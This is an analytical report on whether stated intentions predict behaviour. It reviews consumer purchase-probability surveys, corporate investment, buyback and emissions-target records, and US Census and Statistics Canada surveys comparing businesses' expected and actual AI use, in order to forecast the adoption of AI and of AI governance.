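Juster thought that people's answers to questions about buying plans reflect how likely they think they are to buy. One household says "yes" if it thinks a purchase is more likely than not, while another says "yes" only if it is nearly certain. Households that answer "no" can differ even more, since they include both those that would never buy and those with a one-in-three chance of buying. If households with a one-in-three chance become more common, purchases will rise but the survey may show no change.

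Juster's remedy was to ask people how likely they were to buy. The first attempts show how much the wording matters. One survey by other researchers used a 0-to-10 card called a "Plan-o-meter", but asked how definite people's plans were. Answers clustered at the three labelled points, and the card provided little more information than an ordinary question about intentions. In a pilot near Detroit, the card described every point in words but gave a numerical chance only for the middle one ("50-50"), and too many people chose it.

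For the main test in July 1964, the card gave both words and odds for every point, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" at 0 to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)" at 10. The Census Bureau put the new question to a random sample of about 800 households that had just answered its usual questions about buying intentions. There was no longer an excess of answers in the middle of the scale. Interviewers returned in January 1965 to ask what the households had bought.

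The scale was most useful for households that had said they did not intend to buy a car. Of these 300 households, 180 gave a zero chance of buying within six, twelve or twenty-four months, and they bought 8 cars, a rate of about 4%. The other 120 gave a higher chance for at least one of those periods and bought 24, a rate of 20%. About a tenth of the full sample had answered "don't know" to the ordinary question, and all of them gave a probability on the scale.

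The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car buying between households as the ordinary answers did. Once Juster knew a household's probability, knowing its stated intention added nothing. The average probability was also closer to the share of households that bought a car. While 6% to 7% of households said that they would definitely or probably buy one within six months, the average stated chance was 12%, and 17% bought one. The average probability was still too low, although a strike at the car makers that autumn should have made it too high.

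In this test, the six-month scale hardly distinguished buyers from non-buyers among households that intended to buy, though there were few such households and the strike may have disrupted their plans. The results for household appliances were also less clear. But later work on new products supports the main conclusion. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, recommend asking for probabilities rather than yes/no answers. They add that forecasters still need to estimate people's true intentions from their stated ones. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, likewise warn that stated intentions have systematic biases that need statistical correction.

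### The effect of being asked

Asking people about a plan can change what they do. Morwitz's review covers research on this effect in shopping and voting, including a 1987 study by Greenwald and colleagues, *Increasing voting behavior by asking people if they expect to vote*. A question can make people think about a vague intention, and they may then act on it.

The order of questions can affect how well people's intentions predict their behaviour. Conner and Norman describe studies in which asking people how much they would regret failing to act made their intentions a better predictor of whether they used a sports centre or attended cervical screening, which the researchers checked objectively. This worked only if the regret question came before the intention question, so people apparently had to take the regret into account when forming the intention.

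This creates a problem for anyone who measures conversion by interviewing the same respondents twice. Suppose 40% of companies with a plan would normally carry it out, but 46% do so after a survey reminds them of it. The second interview will show a conversion rate of 46%, and a forecaster who applies that rate to the whole economy, where hardly any company was surveyed, will overestimate adoption. Researchers could check for this by leaving a random group of companies out of the first interview and comparing the share of each group that later appears in a public register of certificates.

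The effect is probably smaller for companies than for individuals. A voter who answers a question about voting can then act on their own, but a compliance manager who says the company plans an audit still needs a budget for it.

### From people to companies

Some of the reasons people in the psychological studies failed to act on their intentions barely apply to companies. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young people forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they were also distracted. A company has calendars and project managers to keep track of its plans, and it can hire people to do work that its existing employees keep putting off.

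Unlike a person who decides to exercise, a company may need several departments to approve its plan. If getting an AI certificate requires approval from the legal, technology and finance departments, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the plan has a 51% chance of getting through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With five departments the chance falls to 33%, and with one it is 80%. The 51% figure is close to the psychologists' "about half" only because the example uses three departments.

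A new head of compliance may drop a predecessor's plan or never hear of it, but may also keep it because the project is already funded and would be awkward to cancel. Staff turnover also makes it harder to measure how stable a company's plans are, since different answers may come from different people. A forecaster could still treat a plan that appears in two successive surveys as more reliable than one that appears only in the latest.

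The findings on specific goals and difficulty should apply well to companies, because they depend little on human psychology. A specific plan leaves a company less to decide, and an expensive one gives it more chances to stop. If-then plans have a rough equivalent in a project with an owner, a start date and an agreed response to likely delays. No experiment described here tested this in companies, but researchers could easily ask in a survey whether a plan has an owner and a start date.

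Social pressure produces weak intentions in individuals, but this finding may not always apply to companies. Pressure from a regulator that can fine a company, or a customer that can cancel a contract, should make the company's plan more reliable. The finding seems more likely to hold when the only pressure is on a company's public image. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives a similar reason to doubt such a plan, since announcing it may be enough to satisfy critics.

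The case for Juster's probability scale is stronger for companies than for households. A manager who would answer "no" because the board has not yet decided could report a 30% chance, and a manager who would answer "yes" could report 60%. Such answers would avoid the wide limits that Manski derived for yes/no answers, at least if managers judge the chances well.

The conversion rate of about half does not transfer so easily, because it varies even among individuals. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, a little more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly reported that they did not. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies and found that the link between exercise intentions and behaviour varied with age, education, health and culture. The rate among Manski's school-leavers also depended heavily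 on what they expected to be doing.

Exercise is also an odd comparison for corporate governance, because people have to keep exercising to meet the guidelines, whereas a company can adopt a written AI policy once, with a template and one approval. More than half of the companies that plan such a policy might well have one two years later. Certification requires an outside auditor, months of records and the cooperation of several departments, so it would not be surprising if well below half of the companies that plan to get certified had done so in that time.

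## Corporate plans with a longer record: investment, buybacks and emissions targets

Researchers have compared companies' plans with the outcomes over many years for the spending on buildings and equipment that companies reported to the government, the share buybacks they announced to shareholders, and the emissions cuts they announced to the public. Each record could serve as a reference class for AI plans, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate. But the success rates are hard to compare because each group of researchers measured success differently.

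### Capital spending

For several decades after the Second World War, the US government surveyed companies about their spending on plant and equipment. According to the Census Bureau, companies reported each quarter what they had spent in the previous quarter and what they planned to spend in each of the next three, so plans could be compared with actual spending. Friend and Bronfenbrenner, who studied the survey's early years, describe a regular sample of more than 2,000 firms. They also sent some companies a special questionnaire asking why their spending in 1949 had differed from their plans. A survey on AI governance could easily include a similar question.

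Lamont (2000), in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns*, found that companies' investment plans at the start of the year explained more than three quarters of the variation in the inflation-adjusted growth of total US business investment between 1948 and 1993. If a quarter of the variance remains unexplained, the typical error is half as large as from predicting average growth every year (√0.25 = 0.5).

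Companies could produce this result while carrying out fewer than three quarters of their plans, because overspending by one company can offset underspending by another. If two companies each plan to spend $10 million, and one spends $5 million while the other spends $15 million, the total matches the plans although neither company followed its own. The statistic also doesn't measure constant bias. If companies spent 10% less than planned every year, their plans could still explain all the variation in growth.

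Companies revised their investment plans during the year, and Lamont found that total spending tended to exceed the plan when profits were high. The revisions had almost no connection with stock returns in the same year. The plans covered only a short period, and most of these companies probably had an annual budget that already included the spending. They also invested every year, so the survey mainly tested whether they could predict the amount.

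### Finance chiefs' forecasts

The CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, provides more recent evidence about managers' accuracy. It asks chief financial officers (CFOs) and other senior finance executives for forecasts, and later asks what happened. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares firms' year-ahead forecasts for sales, prices, unit costs and wages with their actual results, and concludes that the forecasts were close.

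The comparison in an *Internet Appendix* (2026) uses averages for 14 industries in each year from 2022 to 2025, which gives 56 points for each of the four measures. Errors by individual firms can cancel out within an industry, as they can in the investment data. But averaging cannot remove the effect of a common shock. For example, the CFOs failed to foresee how strongly sales would recover in 2021 after the COVID downturn.

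"Overconfidence" can mean being too optimistic about results, or being too sure of a forecast that is right on average. The industry averages are some evidence against excessive optimism in ordinary years, but they can't show whether CFOs are too sure of their forecasts, because a CFO who is certain of 5% growth and one who thinks anything from −10% to 20% is possible may give the same forecast.

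Managers may be less accurate about their own AI projects. Executives in the survey reported that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if executives had overrated their AI projects.

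In the same survey, 58.5% of firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85.4% expected to do so in 2026. This forecast is ambitious. If the two figures describe the same companies and no investor stops, about 65% of the firms that had not invested would have to start within a year (26.9/41.5). The questions also differed, because executives were asked whether their firm had invested at all in 2025, whereas any expected spending above zero counted for 2026, even $1,000 for subscriptions. Among firms that had not invested, 42% considered the technology too immature and 36% said their workforce was untrained. Some of those obstacles could easily last longer than a year.

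### Share buybacks

In an open-market buyback, a company announces that its board has authorised it to buy its own shares up to a maximum number or value. It has no obligation to buy any. The announcement can be useful in itself. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) cites studies that found share prices rose by about 3% on average after such announcements.

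Stephens and Weisbach, in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998), studied 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990. On average, companies bought 74% to 82% of the announced shares within three years. But according to Simkovic's summary of the study, 43% bought less than their target, nearly 17% bought less than a fifth of it, and 10% bought less than a twentieth. The conversion rate therefore ranges from 57% if success means buying the full amount to 90% if a twentieth is enough. Figures for AI impact assessments could vary as widely, depending on how many systems a company has to assess to count as having followed through.

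Many of the shortfalls were reasonable. Stephens and Weisbach found that companies bought back more shares after the price had fallen and when they had more cash. A board that authorises purchases because the shares look cheap has good reason to stop if the price recovers.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found a much weaker record at 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 share buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990. On average, companies had bought only about 43% of the shares available under programmes from the previous ten years. In a typical year they bought 9% of the shares available under a current programme. At that pace, more than half would remain unbought after five years.

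The two studies used different companies and data, and the stock market crash of October 1987 may explain part of the gap between their results. Stephens and Weisbach left out the last quarter of 1987, which Westphal and Zajac's study period includes. Simkovic reports that after the crash, many companies announced large buybacks and then reassured credit-rating agencies that they did not intend to complete them. Plans announced to calm a crisis may be a poor guide to ordinary plans, but they may be relevant to AI governance plans that companies announce after a scandal.

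Westphal and Zajac found that companies whose chief executives had more power over the board bought back less of the stock they had said they would. They measured this power by factors such as whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined since the chief executive took office. Companies also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had not carried out their own buybacks, which suggests that directors learned from those firms that a company could announce a programme without completing it.

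The effect of a chief executive's power was small. A one-point rise on the power index, roughly one standard deviation, reduced purchases by 0.4 percentage points a year, against an average of 9%. Board ties had a larger effect. A company tied only to firms that had bought nothing would buy about two percentage points less a year than one tied only to firms that had completed their programmes. In some of the analyses, companies with more institutional shareholders also carried out less of their programmes. Institutional investors were among those pressing for buybacks, so investors who press a company to adopt a policy don't necessarily press it to carry the policy out.

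David Ikenberry, a finance professor, thought "phantom" buybacks, in which a company announces a programme but buys no shares, were rare, according to *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), a news report on his research. SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015) describes a theory that popular firms have to buy shares to convince investors that the price is too low, because an announcement can't attract more attention to them. If that is right, a little-known company may gain more from the announcement alone.

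### What disclosure changed

From 2004, US companies had to report monthly purchases of their own shares in their quarterly filings. Simkovic followed 365 buyback programmes announced that year. After 20 months the average programme was 80.3% complete, compared with 62.6% in Stephens and Weisbach's data for the 1980s. About 60% of companies had bought the full amount, compared with 41% in the earlier data.

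Simkovic credits the disclosure rule for the higher completion rate, but the two samples are more than a decade apart, and the older study used a method that tends to understate purchases. Simkovic replies that completion was falling before the rule, and that another study, of programmes from 1985 to 1995, found even lower completion with a method that tends to overstate purchases. The older study's method is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference, but a change in market conditions could still explain it.

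The 80.3% may also be too high. Simkovic dropped 91 of the original 510 announcements because the companies' filings were unavailable or lacked the required information, and those companies may have been less likely to buy the shares. Some improvement still seems likely, and it is relevant to AI governance because the rule only required companies to publish what they had done, not to complete their buybacks.

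### Emissions targets

Emissions targets look more like AI governance plans, since companies set many of them voluntarily, years ahead, and partly to satisfy outsiders. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, January 2025) examined 1,041 firms with targets due in 2020. Of these, 633 reported success, 88 had failed, and the researchers could find no outcome for the other 320.

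The success rate depends heavily on how the missing firms are counted. Leaving them out gives 88% (633/721), counting them as failures gives 61%, and counting them as successes gives 92%. Companies have little reason to hide a success, so the true rate is probably nearer 61%, but some of the missing firms may have merged, changed how they measured emissions or replaced the target with a stricter one.

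Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for 2020 but left it out of its financial statements when the year came, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045. A similar change would be almost invisible in an AI governance survey. A company that planned to be certified by 2026 could say in the next survey that it plans to be certified by 2028, and it would appear in both sets of results as a company with a plan.

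Companies that missed their emissions targets faced few consequences. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, but only 26 firms acknowledged doing so. News media covered three of the failures. The published version, Lu (2025), found no significant market reaction and no significant change in media sentiment or environmental scores after a failure. By contrast, the media covered new targets widely and rating agencies viewed them favourably.

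Even the 61% may overstate how well companies followed through on their plans. They chose their own targets, so some could have picked reductions they already expected to make. The deadline also fell in the first year of the pandemic, when less travel and production lowered many companies' emissions. A company could therefore have met its target without doing much of what it had planned.

Few companies seem to have funded their climate plans. Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 95% of companies had a policy commitment to act on climate, but only 2% had disclosed plans to move capital away from high-carbon assets or align their spending with their long-term goals. Some may have had spending plans they did not publish, but the gap is so large that a forecaster should not treat a climate policy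 as evidence of a budget.

Investors may be able to tell which targets are serious. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. Prices fell more for companies with more credible disclosures, and larger falls were followed by larger emissions cuts. One explanation is that investors expected these companies to spend money meeting their targets. The study also found that companies had an incentive to announce targets when executives' pay depended on environmental and social goals.

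### Comparing the records

| | Capital spending | Buybacks | Emissions targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Within the year | Open-ended; studies follow them for up to three years or more | A fixed year, here 2020 |
| Money | Probably in the annual budget | Authorised, but the company need not spend it | Spending plans rarely disclosed |
| What the company states | An amount in dollars | A maximum number or value of shares | A cut in emissions |
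| Outside check | A later round of the same survey | Quarterly filings since 2004 | Mainly the company's own disclosures |
| Result | Plans explained over three quarters of the variation in growth | Companies bought 74% to 82% of announced shares on average, or about 43% in Westphal and Zajac's sample | 61% of firms reported success; 31% had no known outcome |

The results are consistent with capital spending plans being the most reliable of the three, as one would expect if short horizons, committed money and outside checks make plans reliable. The same reasoning would put emissions targets last, but the results don't clearly place them below buybacks. 57% of companies in Stephens and Weisbach's study completed their buyback in full, while 61% of companies reported meeting an emissions target. The emissions figure is probably higher because companies can set themselves easy targets, so a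 high completion rate may depend more on how much companies promised than on how reliable they are.

Comparisons within one kind of plan are therefore more useful. Simkovic's before-and-after comparison is imperfect, but it looks only at buybacks. It supports the idea that companies follow through more often when they have to publish the result.

None of these studies provides all the rates needed to forecast the spread of an AI practice. The buyback and emissions studies follow only companies that made an announcement, so they give a conversion rate but not the rate of unplanned adoption. The investment data include unplanned spending, but they are in dollars, so one large manufacturer can count for more than hundreds of small firms. A forecast of the share of companies using AI usually counts each company once.

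### What planned AI use resembles

Plans to use AI are most like plans for capital spending. Survey questions often cover the next six or twelve months, and a company has to pay for the AI system and benefits only if it uses the system. The CFO Survey suggests that finance executives can forecast ordinary business conditions a year ahead reasonably well.

But companies buy much of their AI as services rather than equipment. Small firms in the CFO Survey expected to spend about 65% of their 2026 AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, and 7% on hardware. Large firms expected to spend 54% and 13%. A company can start a subscription in an afternoon, so a plan to use AI should be easier to carry out than a plan to build a factory. The AI plan is also easier to cancel, and companies that had no plan can start using AI just as quickly.

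The investment record also comes from companies that had bought equipment for years, while many firms planning to use AI will be doing so for the first time, with no past spending to guide them. Investment plans missed the recovery of 2021, and even well-informed AI plans could prove too low, because AI is improving quickly and a better or cheaper product could lead many firms to adopt it at once.

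### What planned AI governance resembles

No single type of corporate plan is a good comparison for all of AI governance. A written AI policy or a new committee most closely resembles the long-term incentive plans for executives that Westphal and Zajac also studied. Companies adopted these plans to show shareholders that pay would depend on performance, but 54% of them never granted any shares under the plan. A forecaster would have recorded every company as a success if formal adoption counted, but fewer than half if only use did. Forecasters of AI governance likewise have to decide whether to count a committee that has been formed but has never reviewed a system.

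Plans for regular impact assessments are closer to buybacks. The board can approve the programme in one meeting, but staff must then do the work over months or years, and the company can stop partway. The comparison is weak on motive, because a company may abandon a buyback when its shares become expensive, whereas one that stops assessing its AI systems has more likely run out of staff or interest. Assessments also cost far less than the buybacks in Simkovic's sample, which averaged about $514 million, so lack of money should stop fewer of them.

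General promises to strengthen AI governance within a few years most resemble emissions targets. Both can improve a company's reputation when it makes them, and outsiders may not notice if it later drops them. Companies are probably less likely to carry out plans they report in an anonymous survey than to meet emissions targets, because the targets studied had been disclosed and researchers could look them up. However, a company has more control over its policies and committees than over its emissions, which also depend on demand and the energy supply. A legal deadline for AI governance would weaken the comparison further, since most of the emissions targets were voluntary.

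The record of buybacks after 2004 is most relevant to companies' plans for AI certification, because outsiders can check whether a company was certified. But US companies had to report their share purchases whether or not they completed the buyback programme. A company that gives up on an AI certificate usually has nothing to report, and a register lists only the companies that succeeded.

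## Official surveys of planned AI use, checked against later use

The US and Canadian statistical agencies ask businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect or plan to use it. They repeat both questions, so anyone can compare the expectations with later use. The surveys don't cover AI governance, but they have large random samples, and the agencies sell no AI products or audits.

### What the Census Bureau asks

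The US Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, divided into six panels of roughly 200,000. The Bureau contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each business is contacted every 12 weeks for about a year. About 16% responded in the first few months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the response rate had fallen to about 10% by the winter of 2025–26, but about 117,000 businesses still took part.

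One question asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. The other asks "do you think this business will be using" AI during the next six months. A business that already uses AI and means to continue will answer yes to both. The second question therefore measures the share of all businesses that expect to be using AI (the expected-use share), not the share that plan to start.

The gap between the share of businesses using AI and the share expecting to use it in six months can understate how many plan to start. Bonney and colleagues' 2024 paper shows this by cross-tabulating the two answers. In the survey's first winter, about 5.0% of businesses used AI and about 6.5% expected to be using it in six months, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The 6.5% consisted of 3.4% that used AI and expected to continue, 2.8% that did not use it but expected to start, and about 0.3% that didn't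 know whether they already used it. The last two groups total 3.1%, about twice the gap, because about 1.6% of businesses used AI but expected to stop or were unsure whether they would continue.

The questions also cover different lengths of time. A business that expects to use AI, tries it for one month in the spring and then stops has predicted correctly, but it won't count as a user when the Bureau asks about two weeks in the summer. Expectations could therefore look slightly too high even if every business predicted its own AI use correctly.

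Because the same businesses answer several times a year, the Bureau could match each business's expectation with its answer 24 weeks later and calculate what share of the businesses that expected to use AI went on to do so. The comparisons researchers have published use national and industry totals, in which opposite errors by individual businesses cancel out.

### How close the expectations came

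*AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, July 2026) compares the survey's expectations for 2023 to 2026 with later use. Their employer, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, summarises the results in *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. On average, expectations came within two percentage points of actual use, but accuracy varied greatly across industries. Businesses first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at close to the expected rate.

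TechInformed, a technology news site, reports the paper's figures for the start and end of the period. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Businesses in two industries still underestimated the growth in their AI use: finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services.

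The Census Bureau's readings for late 2023 show bigger changes than Highfill and Samuels report. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses used AI and 6.3% expected to, which implies growth of 70%. By late February 2024, 5.4% used it, a rise of 46%. Highfill and Samuels may have smoothed out the noise in the fortnightly readings. Their 14% rise, from a base near 4%, is about 0.6 points over six months. This matches the trend of 1.2 points a year that Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted to the survey's first year. In both sets of figures, AI use grew less than businesses expected.

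An average miss of two points is half of the total when 4% of businesses use AI and a tenth when 20% do. Predicting no change would have done no worse during the survey's first two years. Use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in September 2025, or about 1.6 points every six months, so that forecast would have missed by about 1.6 points on average. The comparison is a little unfair if the two-point average covers individual industries, whose figures fluctuate more than the national total.

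Highfill and Samuels describe the improvement as a learning curve, though they want more years of data to confirm it. Businesses may well have learned, but the forecast also got easier. In the first winter, existing users made up 52% of the businesses that expected to be using AI. By late 2025, when 18% of businesses used AI and 21% expected to, that share could have been as high as 86%. A business can easily predict that it will keep using software it already has, so expectations would have become more accurate even if businesses without AI were no better at predicting whether they would start. Forecasters should therefore not expect the same accuracy from plans for AI certificates, which very few companies hold yet.

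The direction of the error can change within one industry, as it did in finance. In the survey's first months, 6.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, and their expectations implied that about 10.2% would six months later. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives growth figures that imply 7.3% in September 2024 and 16.6% a year later. The industry had overestimated by about three points, but it probably passed 10.2% around the start of 2025, roughly half a year later than expected.

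Finance businesses more recently underestimated the growth in their AI use by about one point, a miss that could easily come from sampling. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports that in November 2025 they expected use to rise by about three points in six months. Use rose from about 30% at the end of the year to 33.9% in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Goldschlag puts the standard error of such industry figures at one to three points.

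### Expectations against persistence

The share of companies expecting to use AI has been higher each time than the share currently using it. The expected share is therefore a more accurate forecast than assuming that use won't change whenever later use ends up above the midpoint between the two shares, which was 19.5% for the forecast made in late 2025.

The published figures allow four such comparisons. Each error in the table is the forecast minus later use, in percentage points, so a negative error means the forecast was too low.

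| Forecast made | Use at the time | Expected-use share | Use about six months later | Error of persistence | Error of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | −1.7 | +0.9 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| January 2025 | About 7% | About 9% | About 9% | −2 | 0 |
| Late 2025 | 18% | 21% | Just over 21% | −3 | 0 |

Allen found that about 9% of businesses in January 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June. The 7% is an estimate, interpolated linearly between the 5.7% and 9.6% that Allen's figures imply for September 2024 and September 2025.

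The average absolute error was about half a point for expectations and nearly two points for persistence (assuming no change). But the two comparisons from the survey's first year are much less favourable to expectations than the later two. Persistence was more accurate in February 2024. Expectations were more accurate in September 2023 only because the opening reading was unusually low and the closing one rather high. If use really rose by 0.6 points, as Poleg's trend suggests, persistence would have been more accurate then too.

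Large businesses overestimated their future AI use by more. Among those with at least 250 employees, 7.2% used AI in the survey's first months and 11.0% expected to use it later. The Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) shows a trend line that had reached only 7.8% by August 2024. Assuming no change would have given an error of less than one percentage point, compared with about three for the businesses' own expectations.

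How well expectations from late 2025 predicted AI use depends somewhat on the date used for comparison. The Bureau's reading for early May 2026 was 19.8%, just above the midpoint between no change and the expected share, so expectations would have been slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change. A WeWork analysis of the survey, described in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, shows use rising from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the expected-use share for that period at 22%. By July, a forecast of no change was off by four percentage points, while expectations were off by less than half a point.

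Goldschlag thinks businesses' expectations gave advance warning that AI use would grow faster. The share of businesses expecting to use AI started to climb in August 2024, but use did not begin to rise faster until the start of 2025. Poleg instead finds that growth in use sped up around 25 August 2024, from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. If so, expectations and use sped up together, and expectations gave no advance warning. Poleg calls the date exploratory, and the fortnightly readings are probably too noisy to settle a difference of a few months.

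Past trends did not predict the growth in AI use either. In December 2024, the Census Bureau calculated that businesses with at least 250 employees would take another six years to reach 25% use if the trend continued. By May 2026, 37% of businesses that size reported using AI. The Bureau had broadened its question in the meantime, but even half of 37% is well above the roughly 13% that the earlier trend implied for that date.

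### Forecasts that a change of wording left unresolved

Until November 2025, the survey question covered AI use "in producing goods or services". It now covers use in any business function, a change that nearly doubled the reported share of businesses using AI. Businesses that answered the old question in the six months before the change were forecasting the narrower kind of use, which nobody was measuring by the time their forecasts could be checked.

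According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, the last readings under the old wording were about 10% for current use and 14% for expected use. The 14% and the 18% reported at the end of the year measure different things, so the four-point gap doesn't show that businesses underestimated their use. A comparable figure would have provided a useful test, because businesses expected a larger rise than in any of the four forecasts in the table.

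### Canada's plans for the next twelve months

Statistics Canada asks businesses about their plans to use AI each summer and about their actual use each spring. In the *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026*, it asks both current users and non-users whether they plan to use AI for their goods or services in the coming year. About 9,000 businesses respond to each survey.

In the summer of 2024, 10.6% of businesses planned to use AI, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2024). The following spring, 12.2% reported having used it in the previous 12 months. The 2025 edition put planned use at 14.5%, and *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put actual use at 19.2%. Actual use exceeded planned use by 1.6 percentage points the first time and 4.7 the second.

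Plans were still more accurate than a forecast of no change in both years. Use was 6.1% in the spring of 2024, so a no-change forecast would have been 6.1 points too low in the first year and 7.0 points too low in the second. Adding the previous year's rise to the latest figure would have been more accurate than either in the second year. It gives 12.2 + 6.1 = 18.3%, less than a point too low. This method could not have been used for the first year, because the agency first asked about AI use in 2024.

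The true misses may have been larger, because the spring survey takes place about nine months after the summer one, when businesses still had three months to carry out their plans and use was rising. However, Bryan, Sood and Johnston (2024) warn in their analysis of planned use that quarters are hard to compare directly because each quarter's survey samples different businesses.

The size of the error also varied by industry:

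| Industry | Planned to use AI, summer 2025 | Had used AI, spring 2026 | Error of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 31.5% | 40.4% | −8.9 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 26.3% | 32.4% | −6.1 |
| Information and cultural industries | 38.6% | 42.3% | −3.7 |
| Construction | 9.2% | 9.2% | 0 |
| Wholesale trade | 7.8% | 7.9% | −0.1 |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 4.9% | 4.5% | +0.4 |

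Plans were accurate in industries where few businesses use AI and too low in industries where many do. Finance and professional services businesses underestimated their use by even more in Canada than in the US. The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast between industries, because Statistics Canada singled out those with the highest and lowest use in 2026, whose figures are more likely to be high or low partly by chance. Larger businesses also underestimated their use. Among those with at least 100 employees, 20.5% planned to use AI and 27.8% did.

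Some of the underestimate may come from the wording. About 31% of professional services businesses reported using AI in the spring of 2025, yet only 26.3% planned to use it when asked that summer. That many businesses were probably not about to stop using it. The samples may have differed, or some current users may have answered no because they took "plan to use" to mean something new. The American wording, whether the business "will be using" AI, is less open to that reading. Bryan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the planned share may include current users, but there is no way to tell from the survey how many current users counted themselves.

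In the latest Canadian forecast, from the summer of 2026, 25.2% of businesses planned to use AI within 12 months, HRD's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* reports. The natural source for checking this forecast is the survey for the second quarter of 2027. However, Statistics Canada will start publishing new AI statistics that year under a programme called TechStat, so a forecaster should specify in advance which figure counts.

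### How businesses without plans raise the total

Unplanned adoption probably explains much of why more Canadian businesses used AI than had planned to. In the summer of 2025, 14.5% planned to use AI, and the other 85.5% had no plans or were unsure. Actual use was 19.2%. Even if every business that planned to use AI did so, the others must account for at least 4.7 percentage points of that use, or one in 18 of them, leaving aside sampling error. If only 80% of the planners followed through, they account for 11.6 points and the others for 7.6, or about one in 11 of the others. Some of these "unplanned" users may be the businesses that already used AI and misread the question.

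The American figures show how easily this can happen while few businesses use a technology. In the first winter of the Census survey, 2.8% of businesses expected to start using AI, 14.0% did not use it and were unsure whether they would, and 67.4% did not use it and did not expect to. If 4% of that last group had started anyway, that would have added nearly as many users as if every business that expected to start had done so.

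Businesses that say they have no plans to use AI have often not firmly decided against it. Most Canadian businesses without plans say AI is irrelevant to what they produce, but many seem to have changed their minds. Multiplying the share of businesses without plans by the share of those giving this reason puts the group at 53% of all businesses in the summer of 2024, 52% in 2025 and 42% in 2026. A software update or a cheap subscription can be enough for such a business to start using AI. Yes/no answers may also miss growing interest, as Juster pointed out for households, because a business whose chance of using AI rises from 10% to 30% still says no.

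Unplanned adoption could also explain the pattern that Highfill and Samuels found. While AI was spreading slowly, few businesses adopted it without planning to. More failed to carry out plans to adopt it, so the expected-use share was too high. Once AI spread faster, unplanned adopters offset the businesses that hadn't carried out their plans, and for a while outnumbered them. This could have happened without businesses getting any better at predicting their own behaviour. If this explanation is right, expectations will be too high again when adoption slows. If businesses have instead learned to predict better, their expectations should stay accurate.

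### What businesses expect AI to achieve

Highfill and Samuels also checked whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI by comparing businesses' reasons for using it with each industry's later output, inputs and productivity. The reasons came from a 2019 Census survey, in which businesses that had used AI between 2016 and 2018 cited reasons such as improving quality, replacing outdated processes, automating work or expanding the range of goods and services.

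Productivity grew faster in industries where expanding the range of products was a relatively strong motive. But in industries where businesses stressed automation, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence that automation failed, because only 3.2% of US businesses, employing 12.6% of workers, used AI in those years. Businesses without AI therefore still largely determined each industry's figures.

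Company leaders expect AI to have larger effects than they have seen so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Over 80% of the firms reported no effect from AI on their employment or productivity in the past three years. Over the next three, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are consistent, because producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person.

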